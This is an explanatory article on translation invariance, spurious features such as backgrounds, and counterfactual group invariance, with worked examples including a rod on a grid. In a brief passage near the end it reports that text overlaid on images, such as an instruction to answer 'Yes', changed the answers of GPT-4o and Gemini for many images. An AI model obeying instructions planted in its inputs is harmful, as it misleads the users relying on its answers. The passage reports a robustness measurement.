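# Translation invariance, spurious features and counterfactual invariance

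## What it means for a model to ignore a change

In machine learning, a model is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. The best-known kind of invariance is translation invariance. For example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs should give the same answer wherever the animal is in the picture. Other changes that should not matter are not geometric. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that judges the sentiment of a text, whose output should not change when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". A stress test changes an irrelevant part of an input in this way and records whether the prediction changes. The paper relates such tests to a stricter property, counterfactual invariance. A model has this property if its output would have been the same had the irrelevant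 factor been different when the input was created.

A model with perfect translation invariance can still rely on spurious features, meaning features that predict the label (the correct answer for an input) only in the training data. It can also fail counterfactual invariance, even to position. Translation invariance constrains only how the model treats shifted copies of one finished image, so the model can still use any feature that shifting doesn't change, such as overall brightness. It also doesn't constrain how the model responds when position changes before other steps have acted on the image. For example, a sideways shift made before a quarter-turn becomes a vertical shift in the finished image, and a model that ignores sideways shifts may still react to vertical ones. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*,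 prove that counterfactual invariance implies ordinary invariance and that the converse is false.

The points above are mathematical. Researchers still disagree about whether data can ever show that a model is counterfactually invariant, and whether counterfactual invariance makes a model more accurate when conditions change.

### Shifting a finished image

A neural network's representation is the function it computes from the input before the final prediction. The word also refers to that function's output. Mouli and Ribeiro write the representation as Γ and apply a second function to Γ(x) to get probabilities for the possible labels. Arguments about invariance mostly concern Γ because if Γ gives the same output for two inputs, everything computed from that output is also the same for both.

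In a picture three columns wide, one row might have brightness values (5, 0, 2). Shifting the picture one column to the right, and moving the column that falls off the edge back to the left, changes the row to (2, 5, 0). A second shift gives (0, 2, 5), and a third restores the original. The shifts by 0, 1 and 2 columns form a transformation group, which is a set of reversible operations on inputs that is closed under composition, meaning that doing any two in a row has the same effect as an operation in the set.

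*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) lists four conditions for a group, and the shifts on the small grid meet all four. Any two shifts combine into another shift (closure); for example, a shift by 1 followed by a shift by 2 is a shift by 0. The shift by 0 changes nothing, so it is the identity. Each shift has an inverse, so a shift by 2 undoes a shift by 1. Combining three successive shifts gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair one combines first (associativity).

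The shifts are reversible because they wrap around. Without wrap-around, a shift would discard a column of pixels, and no later shift could restore it. Mouli and Ribeiro also use wrap-around shifts, on images 60 pixels wide, which have 60 such shifts. Wrap-around is an idealisation, since a dog that walks out of one side of a real scene does not reappear on the other.

A function f has group invariance if applying any operation in a given group to its input leaves its output unchanged, so that f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x and every operation T in the group. The sum of the row and its largest value are invariant to shifts, staying at 7 and 5 respectively. The leftmost pixel is not invariant, because its value changes between 5, 2 and 0.

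People often confuse invariance with equivariance. When the input to an equivariant function shifts, the output shifts with it. For example, subtracting from each pixel the pixel to its left, wrapping around at the edge, turns (5, 0, 2) into (3, −5, 2). The same operation turns the shifted row (2, 5, 0) into (2, 3, −5), which is the earlier result shifted by one column. The output has changed, so the function is equivariant but not invariant. The convolutional layers of image-recognition networks behave this way, as *Geometric Deep Learning* points out, although signal-processing textbooks routinely call the property "shift-invariance". Such a network typically becomes invariant only later, when it pools the whole grid into one summary, such as the largest entry, which is 3 for both (3, −5, 2) and (2, 3, −5). Formally, invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the transformation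 of the output is the identity, as *A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes.

A translation-invariant classifier can still rely on a spurious feature, such as the sum of the pixels. Suppose that in some training set every dog was outdoors at noon and every cat was in a dim living room. Total brightness would separate the dogs from the cats perfectly, and it is the same for all shifted copies of a picture. A classifier based only on brightness would therefore be translation invariant, but it would misclassify a dog in a dim living room. The condition f(Tx) = f(x) compares a picture only with its own shifted copies, and shifting a picture of a dog at noon can't produce a picture of the same dog at dusk.

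### Observing, setting, and asking about the same case

To say what a picture would have looked like if the light or the position had been different, one needs an account of how the picture was produced. This account is usually a structural causal model, a set of equations that express each variable as a function of its causes and of independent noise, which stands for everything the equations leave out. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The height of the flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter, but someone could set it directly with kerosene and a match. The meat would still cook according to the flame, and the gas knob would stay where it was.

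*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives a model small enough to work through by hand. Its three variables are E, the time a student spends in an after-school programme; H, the amount of homework the student does; and S, the exam score. Each is measured in standard deviations above or below its average, and the U terms are noise.

E = U_E

H = 0.5 × E + U_H

S = 0.7 × E + 0.4 × H + U_S

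Let Z, the variable whose influence we are asking about, be homework, H. We might want to know three different things about the value H = 2.

Someone might use the school's records to predict the scores of students who did that much homework. Time in the programme raises homework, so heavy homework is evidence of time in the programme. If the noise is normally distributed, students with H = 2 have an average E of 1, so their expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.5.

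The school might instead make every student do that much homework. H = 2 then replaces the equation for H, and homework no longer gives any information about the programme. The average E stays at 0, so the expected score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The difference of 0.7 between the two answers comes entirely from the programme, which raises both homework and scores.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. For example, suppose Joe has E = 0.5, H = 1 and S = 1.5, and we want to know what his score would have been if he had done twice as much homework. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell answer this in three steps. The first, abduction, uses Joe's record to calculate his noise terms, which are U_H = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and U_S = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. The second, action, replaces the equation for H with H = 2. The third, prediction,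 runs the altered model with Joe's noise terms and gives a score of 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

So H = 2 gives 1.5 if we observe it, 0.8 if we set it, and 1.9 if we imagine it for Joe. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about interventions are typically about the future, while counterfactual questions are about a case that has already happened. The three kinds of question also form a ladder. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), a model rich enough to answer the higher kind can also answer the lower ones, but a model that can answer only the lower kind generally can't answer the higher. Joe's 1.9 depends on the equations, and in particular on the assumption that his noise terms would have stayed the same. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this extra requirement with a game of chance.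 To replay a round with one thing changed, we have to know whether the replay uses the same roll of the die or a new one.

The last step up the ladder matters because an intervention can change individual cases while leaving the overall statistics alone. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two coins. Z is one fair coin, the noise is another, and the outcome is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. The outcome is 1 half of the time whether Z is set to heads or tails. An experiment that compared the two groups would therefore show no effect, even though turning Z over would have reversed the outcome in every case.

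A predictive model takes an input X, which is influenced by a nuisance variable Z that should not influence the prediction. The counterfactual input X(z) is the input that would have arisen if someone had set Z to z with all noise held fixed, just as 1.9 is the score that would have arisen for Joe. Counterfactual invariance requires the model to give the same output for X(z) and X(z') in every case, not only on average, for any values z and z'. Editing a finished review is not quite the same as changing its writer's mood, because a reviewer in a different mood might have written different sentences throughout. Similarly, moving an object before taking a photograph produces a different picture from shifting the image afterwards.

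### Where misleading associations come from

How a model comes to depend on Z has to do with whether the input causes the label, Y, or the label causes the input. Sometimes the input causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful, so a program that predicts the votes from the text works in the causal direction. Often the label causes the input. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) gives the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand movements that produce the image. A program that identifies the digit from the image infers a cause from its effect, so it works in the anti-causal direction.

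The direction matters because Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism does not depend on how often each of its inputs occurs. If the mix of reviews changed, readers would still vote on a given review as they did before. With digits, the mechanism runs from intention to image, so a change in the mix of digits can change the rule for reading an image even if nobody's handwriting changes. Suppose that one in ten 7s and one in ten 1s come out as the same ambiguous stroke. That stroke is a 7 half of the time if the two digits are equally common, but 80% of the time if there are four 7s for every 1.

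In either direction, Z and Y can be correlated without Z having any effect on Y. This can happen through confounding, in which an unobserved common cause influences both. Veitch and colleagues imagine that people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and that book buyers also give more helpful votes. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of book reviews are positive and 80% earn a helpful vote, that both figures are 40% for clothes, and that within each kind of product the mood of a review makes no difference to the votes. In a shop with equally many reviews of each, 67% of positive reviews earn a helpful vote, compared with 50% of negative ones. A model trained there can use mood to improve its predictions, but mood won't help in a shop that sells only clothes, where 40% of both positive and negative reviews earn a helpful vote.

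The other way Z and Y can become linked is through selection, where whether a case gets into the data depends on both. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high ratings in the training set, regardless of how horror films are rated overall. The link weakens or disappears when the model has to rate every film.

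In all these cases, a spurious association is a statistical link between Z and the label Y that comes from confounding or selection and can change between settings while the mechanisms stay fixed. Such a link can still be useful for prediction. Stork numbers correlate with human birth rates, and a forecaster may do well by using them, as Schölkopf and colleagues observe, although breeding storks would not raise the birth rate. Some links between Z and Y are not spurious. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and readers may find it more helpful for that reason. In that case, mood affects the votes through the text. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which dependencies a given application should tolerate.

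Researchers have defined invariance relative to four kinds of change. Some consider a group of transformations applied to a finished input, and want the output to be the same for the input and every transformed copy. Mouli and Ribeiro consider an intervention on the process that generates the data. They want the representation to be the same as it would have been if that process had selected a different irrelevant transformation, with everything else unchanged. Veitch and colleagues consider a change to a named attribute in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They want the prediction to stay the same when that attribute takes another value and the input changes accordingly. Others consider a change of environment, where environments are settings with different distributions but some shared mechanisms. They look for a representation whose relation to the label holds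 in all of them.

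## The case for building symmetry into the model

A dog's position in a photograph doesn't change what it is. Anyone who knows this before collecting data can build it into the model instead of leaving the model to learn it. A flexible network needs to see dogs in many positions to learn this, and it may still misclassify a dog in a position missing from the training images. A network whose structure prevents position from affecting its output doesn't need those examples and can't make that mistake. The argument is strongest where the symmetry is certain, and *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) gives fundamental physics and medical imaging as examples.

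### Convolution, averaging and augmentation

A convolutional layer slides a filter, which is a small set of weights, along the image and computes a weighted sum, or response, at each position. The earlier example, which turned (5, 0, 2) into (3, −5, 2) by subtracting each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it, used a filter with weights of 1 and −1. Because a filter applies the same weights everywhere, shifting the image only shifts the responses, even after further convolutional layers. Global pooling then replaces all the responses with one number that doesn't depend on their order, such as their maximum or average. In symbols, if C stands for the convolutional layers, P for the pooling and T for a shift, then P(C(Tx)) = P(T(C(x))) = P(C(x)).

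There is a more general method that works for any function f and any finite group. We apply every operation in the group to the input, compute f each time, and take the average:

F(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(gx), summing over all operations g in the group G, where |G| is the number of operations.

F is invariant because the shifted copies of a shifted picture are the same pictures as before in a different order. For example, the leftmost pixel of (5, 0, 2) is not invariant, but its average over the three shifts is 7/3 whichever shift we start from. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, show that F is also the invariant function closest to f in mean squared difference, provided that the group leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. What averaging removes is the part of f that varies around F and cancels out over the group. (Researchers also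 use this average, known as the Reynolds operator, to construct a network's weights.)

Averaging a network's output over every wrap-around shift of a 224 by 224 pixel picture would take 50,176 runs to classify that one picture. Convolution followed by pooling achieves the same invariance in one run.

Data augmentation is an easier substitute for building in the symmetry. During training, the programmer adds randomly shifted copies of the images and keeps their labels. A network that gives a different answer for a shifted copy then has a higher training error, so training pushes it towards invariance. The result is approximate, since training covers only some shifts of some images and nothing forces the network to behave the same way on others. But augmentation doesn't require a new architecture. The transformations don't have to form a group either, so it works just as well with shifts that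 push part of the picture out of the frame.

### The gain when the symmetry is true

Until 2021, most theory on this subject gave upper bounds on the error of invariant models, which could not show that an invariant model actually does better than an ordinary one. Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the difference exactly for linear models. Suppose that a model predicts a number from d inputs, that it learns from n examples by least squares, and that n is greater than d + 1. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed and the true relationship is invariant, averaging the fitted model over the group lowers its expected squared error by

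σ² × (d − m) / (n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and m is the dimension of the space of invariant linear functions. For wrap-around shifts of a row of pixels, m is 1, because an invariant linear function has to give every pixel the same weight. With 60 pixels and 100 examples, the error falls by 59/39, or about 1.5 times the noise variance. With 1,000 examples it falls by only 0.06 times the noise variance. The gain is always positive, but it matters most when data are scarce.

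*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) extends the analysis to kernel regression, which can fit curved relationships and resembles some neural networks. It finds that a finite group in effect multiplies the number of examples by the size of the group, so n pictures with 60 possible shifts act like 60n pictures. Under the paper's assumptions, this lowers the bound on the error by a factor of between about 8 and 60, depending on how smooth the true function is. Continuous groups, such as rotations by any angle, can bring a further gain because they reduce the number of dimensions in the problem. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) had already found that the gain can approach the size of the group and that, under its assumptions, no method can do better asymptotically.

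These theorems assume that the label really is invariant, and they measure error on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. They therefore support building in a true symmetry to learn from fewer examples, but they don't address what happens when the distribution changes.

### How close real networks come

Real convolutional networks are not exactly translation invariant, for at least two reasons. One is that many networks reduce the resolution to save computation, keeping only some of a layer's responses, such as every second one. This makes the pooled output depend on position. For example, keeping every second response from (3, −5, 2) leaves 3 and 2, whose maximum is 3, while doing the same to the shifted version, (2, 3, −5), leaves 2 and −5, whose maximum is 2.

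Invariance can also fail at the border, because networks commonly pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. A filter that outputs the value of the pixel to the right turns (0, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 1, 0). But it turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 0), because its response to the bright pixel would fall outside the image. Global max pooling then gives 1 for the first image and 0 for the second, so the network's output can depend on whether the bright pixel is on the left or the right.

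Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that convolutional networks can use position in the image even when it is irrelevant to the task. They drew a red and a green block on a black background and trained a four-layer convolutional network with global pooling to tell which colour was on the left. The pair's position in the image didn't affect the correct answer, but in the training images one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. With ordinary zero padding, the network scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement and 8.4% when the two classes swapped places. When Kayhan and van Gemert widened the padding so that every filter weight passed over every pixel, the network scored 89.7% on both sets.

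This is good evidence for building in symmetry. Position was a spurious feature, and enforcing invariance to it prevented the collapse. It also lowered the network's score by ten points on the test where the shortcut still worked, so someone choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked the worse network.

The effect can reach every part of a standard 224-pixel image, where no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the border. ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, could still locate an object 128 pixels from the border. The wider padding also helped most when data were scarce, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images per category, but made little difference with the full training set.

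In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) asked whether architecture or augmentation matters more. He placed handwritten digits in a frame of 40 by 40 pixels, shifted them by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and measured how much the network's output changed. He compared five small architectures, training each once on 50,000 centred digits and once on four randomly shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits, so that both training sets were the same size. Every network trained with augmentation was less sensitive to shifts than every network trained without it. Even a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, did better than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits.

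That result doesn't refute the argument from convolution and pooling, because none of the five networks used global pooling. They all ended in a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each position and so can respond to where a feature is. In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) later found that the shift was still visible in the output of the last convolutional layer of similar networks. When they shrank that output to a single pixel, which has only one position, sensitivity to shifts dropped sharply.

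Many current vision models are transformers, which have less translation invariance built in. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and attaches a position code to each. A one-pixel shift moves a strip of pixels from each patch into the next, so every patch's contents change. A shift by a whole patch keeps the contents of each patch together but gives them a different position code.

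Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers. A random wrap-around shift by whole pixels left its prediction unchanged for 91.4% of ImageNet test images. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the original images, but 70.9% when an adversary chose the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction. They then redesigned the parts of the network that respond to position. The new version kept its prediction for 99.5% of images, and its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.3% under the worst shift. Training the new version took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original.

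A moving camera brings new parts of the scene into the frame instead of wrapping the old ones around. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by cropping a larger picture at slightly different places. They tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two models trained on very large image collections, by finding which of 1,300 images from the same category had the most similar representation. Some one-pixel shift changed the best match for 43% of images with OpenCLIP and 38% with DINOv2. The predicted category changed less often, for 15% and 7% of images. Even a network designed to ignore wrap-around shifts had a different best match for about one image in ten. Exact invariance to one group of changes therefore doesn't guarantee invariance to a similar change outside that group.

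Models that answer questions about pictures are also sensitive to shifts. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested them on images shifted sideways by up to 16 pixels with wrap-around. At least one of these shifts changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For five smaller open models, the figure ranged from 11% to 24%. Newer models have replaced the two commercial ones, so these figures may not describe the best systems of 2026.

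Some evidence points the other way. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) pasted a picture into each cell of a three-by-three grid and compared its representation with that of its caption. In all five models tested, the match was about the same in every cell. The two findings may be compatible, because a representation can keep the general content of a picture while changing in details that decide between close answers.

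Imperfect translation invariance is still common, but it is largely an engineering problem. Michaeli and Soudry removed most of it from one model with almost no loss of accuracy, although training took seven times as much compute.

### A classifier that measures green

Perfect translation invariance would still leave a more basic problem, which is that a classifier can rely on the background instead of the animal. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. A classifier calculates the average amount of green in each picture and answers "cow" if it is high and "camel" if it is low. It is right for 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures, or 95%. If we swap the backgrounds, so that grass becomes sand and sand becomes grass, it is right for only 100, or 5%.

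Like the brightness classifier, the green classifier is exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts. Averaging it over all shifts or training it on shifted copies gives back the same classifier, so none of the methods above would improve it. A classifier that used the animal's shape and was right 90% of the time would be just as invariant, but less accurate on the training data than the green one. The theorems don't help either, because they compare errors within one distribution, where green is a good predictor.

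Real classifiers are not this crude, but they do use backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled in the holes. From the backgrounds alone, six representative models still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. The team then pasted objects onto backgrounds from photographs of other categories. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar backgrounds to the most different, and all 35 models showed the decline, including convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on both images and text. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy instead rose as the mismatch grew.

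Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, searched for the pairing of eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background that is hardest for image classifiers. He used 20 classifiers to find it, then tested others on new photographs, excluding those whose accuracy changed noticeably when he pasted an object back into its own surroundings. The remaining 14 scored 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Most of the drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the first 20 classifiers, putting an airplane in front of a building lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while no background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about two points.

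Pasting the same object onto different backgrounds gives stronger evidence about a classifier's reliance on background than comparing natural photographs does. CounterAnimal, a benchmark that compares photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, can't hold the animal fixed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a lower score on the benchmark's harder set doesn't by itself show reliance on the background. An animal in an unusual place might also be smaller or partly hidden. The pasting studies avoid this problem, and they suggest that current classifiers rely mainly on the object but also depend on the background, moderately on average and heavily for some combinations of object and background.

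### Adding more symmetries

Defenders of built-in symmetry can reply that the cow classifier is invariant to the wrong group of transformations. If colour shouldn't matter, we can enforce invariance to changes of colour as well as to shifts, and do the same for other nuisances as we discover them. This works for many nuisances. Rotations and reflections form groups, and so do changes of brightness that add the same amount to every pixel, as long as no pixel reaches its minimum or maximum value.

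The cow example shows that the reply is harder to carry out than it sounds, because each symmetry removes one clue to the background and leaves others. The six ways of reordering a picture's red, green and blue channels form a group. Suppose that grass has average values of (60, 180, 30) and sand (210, 160, 110), so grass has more green. Averaging the green measurement over the six orders replaces it with the mean of the three channels, which is 90 for grass and 160 for sand. A classifier that answers "cow" when this mean is low ignores the order of the channels but still separates grass from sand perfectly, now by brightness. If we enforce invariance to brightness too, a more flexible classifier can use the texture of the ground.

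Enforcing too many symmetries also removes information that the task needs. A digit classifier that ignores half-turns can't tell a 6 from a 9. Kayhan and van Gemert acknowledge that even position can be informative, since photographs usually show the sky at the top and sofas near the bottom.

Some nuisances, such as the background of an image, have no known transformation group, at least none that acts on the finished input. Replacing whatever is behind a cow with a particular stretch of sand is not reversible, because the same cow on grass and on snow would end up as the same picture. Swapping grass and sand would be reversible, but it would require a partner for every background and a rule for deciding which pixels belong to the animal. No fixed operation on pixel values performs this swap. Bersch and colleagues and Li both relied on existing outlines of the objects, and generating counterfactual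 images requires a trained model to produce the new scene.

Text in a picture is another example, because a pasted label covers pixels that no later operation can recover. When Rosenfeld and colleagues overlaid short red phrases on images, such as an instruction to answer "Yes", at least one phrase changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 41%.

Researchers can still measure reliance on such nuisances by editing individual images. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased an object from a scene, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked models whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent. In a separate test, they pasted in a sentence denying that a visible object was present, and compared this with pasting in a sentence that agreed with the picture. Across 18 models, reliance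 on the scene did not clearly predict reliance on the text (correlation −0.34, 95% interval −0.76 to 0.20). Reducing reliance on one therefore gives little reason to expect less reliance on the other.

Swapping "Mexican" and "Indian" wherever they occur in a text is reversible, so it forms a small group. However, no known reversible operation turns every cheerful review into the one its author would have written in a bad mood. A photographer can change a cow's background by moving it from grass to sand and back, but that changes the scene before the camera records it.

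## A translation-invariant representation that fails when position is changed

Mouli and Ribeiro require a representation to ignore irrelevant changes at any step in generating the input, not only changes to the finished image. They use a causal model to show why the order of the steps matters.

### Relevant and irrelevant steps

The causal model begins with a hidden input in a standard form, for example an upright digit in the middle of a frame. The process then transforms this input. Which transformations matter depends on the task. If the task is to say which way up a picture is, rotations matter to the label and sideways shifts don't. In slightly simplified notation,

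X = T(D, Z) X₀

Y = h(X₀, D, U_Y)

Here X₀ is the hidden input, D selects the transformations that matter, and the nuisance variable Z selects the ones that don't. T(D, Z) is the overall transformation and U_Y is noise. D and Z are independent, and Z does not appear in the second equation, so changing Z never changes the correct answer.

D and Z each select a sequence of transformations, and the process alternates between steps from the two sequences. It might shift the picture, rotate it and then shift it again. Any step can be the identity, so a process that only rotates is a special case. The relevant transformations form one group and the nuisance transformations form another. Together they generate a larger group, the combined group.

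Mouli and Ribeiro use a counterfactual coupling to compare a picture with what it would have been under a different Z. Coupling two random quantities means generating them from a shared source of randomness, so that one can compare them case by case. They illustrate this with a six-sided die and a twelve-sided die whose results both come from a single roll. A picture X and its counterfactual version have the same hidden input and the same D and differ only in Z, so they have the same label. The coupling serves the same purpose as holding Joe's noise terms fixed in the exam example.

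The replacement value for Z may never occur in the training data. For example, even if every training picture is unshifted, each one still has shifted counterfactuals. Counterfactual group invariance is counterfactual invariance of a representation Γ in a process of this kind, so Γ(X(z)) = Γ(X(z')) must hold for those values too.

### A rod on a small grid

Mouli and Ribeiro use a picture of a rod, either upright or flat, to show that counterfactual invariance differs from ordinary group invariance. For example, the picture could be a grid of five rows and five columns, where the rod's pixels are 1 and all others are 0. The hidden picture is an upright rod that fills rows 2 to 4 of column 3. The label is the rod's orientation, so rotations are relevant and horizontal shifts are not.

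Let the representation be the sum of row 3. The upright rod has one pixel in that row, so the sum is 1. A clockwise quarter-turn about the centre lays the rod along row 3, in columns 2 to 4, and the sum becomes 3. A classifier that outputs "flat" when the sum is above 2 gets both pictures right. Horizontal shifts with wrap-around only reorder the pixels within each row, so the representation is exactly invariant to them.

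Now suppose the process shifts the rod two columns to the right before rotating it. The upright rod is then in column 5. The quarter-turn moves the right-hand column to the bottom row, so the rod ends up flat in row 5. Row 3 is empty, so the sum is 0 and the classifier outputs "upright".

| Steps applied to the hidden picture | Where the rod ends up | Sum of row 3 | Largest row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
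| None | Upright, column 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift two columns | Upright, column 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate | Flat, row 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rotate, then shift two columns | Flat, row 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shift two columns, then rotate | Flat, row 5 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier fails because the shift comes before the rotation, which turns a horizontal displacement into a vertical one. The same shift after the rotation would be harmless. An early shift of a single column is enough to cause the failure, since the rod ends up flat in row 4. Of the five possible early shifts, only the shift by 0 gives the right answer for a flat rod.

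Using the largest row sum instead of the sum of row 3 fixes the classifier. Horizontal shifts don't change any row sum, and vertical shifts only move the sums to different rows, so the largest sum stays the same under both. The largest sum is 1 for an upright rod and 3 for a flat one, wherever the rod is on the grid.

Both representations classify the training pictures perfectly because the training pictures in this example contain no shifts. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help a learning algorithm choose between the two representations.

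### Counterfactual group invariance is the stronger condition

Theorem 1 of Mouli and Ribeiro states that counterfactual group invariance implies ordinary invariance to the nuisance group, but that the converse is false. The rod is a counterexample to the converse, because the sum of row 3 is invariant to horizontal shifts but is 3 for one picture and 0 for its counterfactual.

To prove the first part, we start with a representation that has counterfactual group invariance and any picture that the process can produce, and we shift the finished picture sideways. If the last step in making the picture was a sideways shift (possibly by 0), the two shifts combine into a single sideways shift, because the group is closed under composition. The process would therefore have produced the shifted picture if Z had taken another value, with the same hidden input and the same D. The shifted picture is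 thus a counterfactual version of the original, so the representation must give the same output for both.

This argument requires that the nuisance variable can act last, which Mouli and Ribeiro assume by letting Z select any sequence of nuisance transformations. Without that assumption, the first part can fail. For example, a process might give an arrow a half-turn or leave it alone, then place it on the left or right of the frame, with the side as the label. A representation that records only the side is unaffected by the early half-turn, so it is counterfactually invariant. But a half-turn of the finished picture swaps left and right, so the representation isn't invariant to half-turns of its input. If it were, it couldn't distinguish left from right. When a process has a fixed order of steps, neither kind of invariance guarantees the other.

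### When ordinary invariance is enough

The two kinds of invariance coincide if the nuisance group is a normal subgroup of the combined group (Theorem 2). A subgroup N of a group G is normal if g n g⁻¹ belongs to N for every n in N and every g in G. Read from right to left, g n g⁻¹ means "undo g, do n, then do g again".

On the grid, let g be a clockwise quarter-turn and n a shift of two columns to the right. If we turn the picture anticlockwise by a quarter-turn, apply n and then apply g, every pixel moves down two rows. This vertical shift is not in the group of horizontal shifts, so that group isn't normal.

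The group of all 25 two-dimensional shifts on this grid is normal. The same procedure turns a shift of a columns right and b rows down into a shift of a rows down and b columns left, which is still in the group. Using a shift and its inverse in place of the rotations leaves the original shift unchanged, because the order of shifts doesn't matter.

The proof of Theorem 2 uses normality to move nuisance steps to the end. If n' stands for g n g⁻¹, then doing n and then g has the same effect as doing g and then n'. For example, shifting the rod right and then rotating it gives the same picture as rotating it and then shifting it down. Suppose that the process applies a nuisance step n₂, a relevant step g and another nuisance step n₁. If Γ is invariant to the nuisance group, then

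Γ(n₁ g n₂ X₀) = Γ(g n₂ X₀) = Γ(n' g X₀) = Γ(g X₀),

where n' is now g n₂ g⁻¹. The first and last equalities hold because Γ ignores a nuisance transformation of a finished picture, and the middle one holds because of normality. No nuisance step is left in the final expression, so every value of Z leads to the same output. Repeating the argument covers longer sequences.

The condition always holds if the order of relevant and nuisance steps makes no difference. Reordering the colour channels of a picture has the same effect before or after a rotation, so a representation that ignores the order of the channels is also counterfactually invariant to it. The condition can fail for data other than images. Suppose that, in a list of three items, swapping the first two is a nuisance step and swapping the last two is a relevant one. Swapping the last two, then the first two, then the last two again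 turns ABC into CBA. This exchanges the first and third items, which the nuisance swap alone cannot do.

When normality fails, one can enlarge the nuisance group until it holds. The largest row sum does this by being invariant to vertical shifts as well. In the rod's case, this discards nothing that a counterfactually invariant representation could keep, because such a representation must be invariant to vertical shifts anyway. The process can rotate the picture, shift it sideways and rotate it back, which amounts to a vertical shift.

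After proving Theorem 2, Mouli and Ribeiro assume normality for the rest of their paper. Their training method, which looks for invariances that the data don't contradict, therefore only has to learn ordinary group invariances.

### A trained network with the same fault

The rod's representation is hand-made, and a trained network might have found a better one. Mouli and Ribeiro tested this on images of 60 by 60 pixels. The task was to predict how far an image was rotated, whatever its horizontal position. They built a model that was strictly invariant to horizontal wrap-around shifts and trained it on rotated images without any earlier shift. For the test, they shifted each image 20 pixels sideways before rotating it. The model scored 100% on the training data and 75% on the test data. (The description in their appendix swaps the names of the two groups at one point, but the caption and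 the stated task both treat the shift as the nuisance.)

The theory implies that the errors were on images rotated by a quarter-turn in either direction, because only those rotations make the early shift vertical in the finished image. With no rotation or a half-turn, the shift stays horizontal, so a strictly invariant model can't react to it. If the test used the same underlying images as the training data, with the four orientations equally common, the model was right on all the images with no rotation or a half-turn and on half of those with a quarter-turn.

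The experiment confirms that ordinary training can produce a representation with the same fault as the rod. It provides little evidence of how often this happens, because it used one model and one early shift in a task built to expose the problem, and the appendix doesn't report how the result varied between training runs.

### Moving an object is not shifting an image

The rod is on an empty background, so moving the rod produces the same image as shifting the whole picture. In a photograph, the two produce different images, so a translation-invariant model can depend on position in a second way.

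For example, suppose the background is a single row of four pixels, (1, 1, 5, 5), and an object of brightness 9 covers one of them. With the object in the first column, the picture is (9, 1, 5, 5), and with the object in the third column, it is (1, 1, 9, 5). Shifting the first picture by two columns gives (5, 5, 9, 1) instead, because the background moves too. Total brightness is 20 for the first picture and all its shifted copies, but 16 after the object moves, because the object now hides a bright pixel instead of a dark one. A model that uses total brightness is translation invariant, but its output still depends on where the object is.

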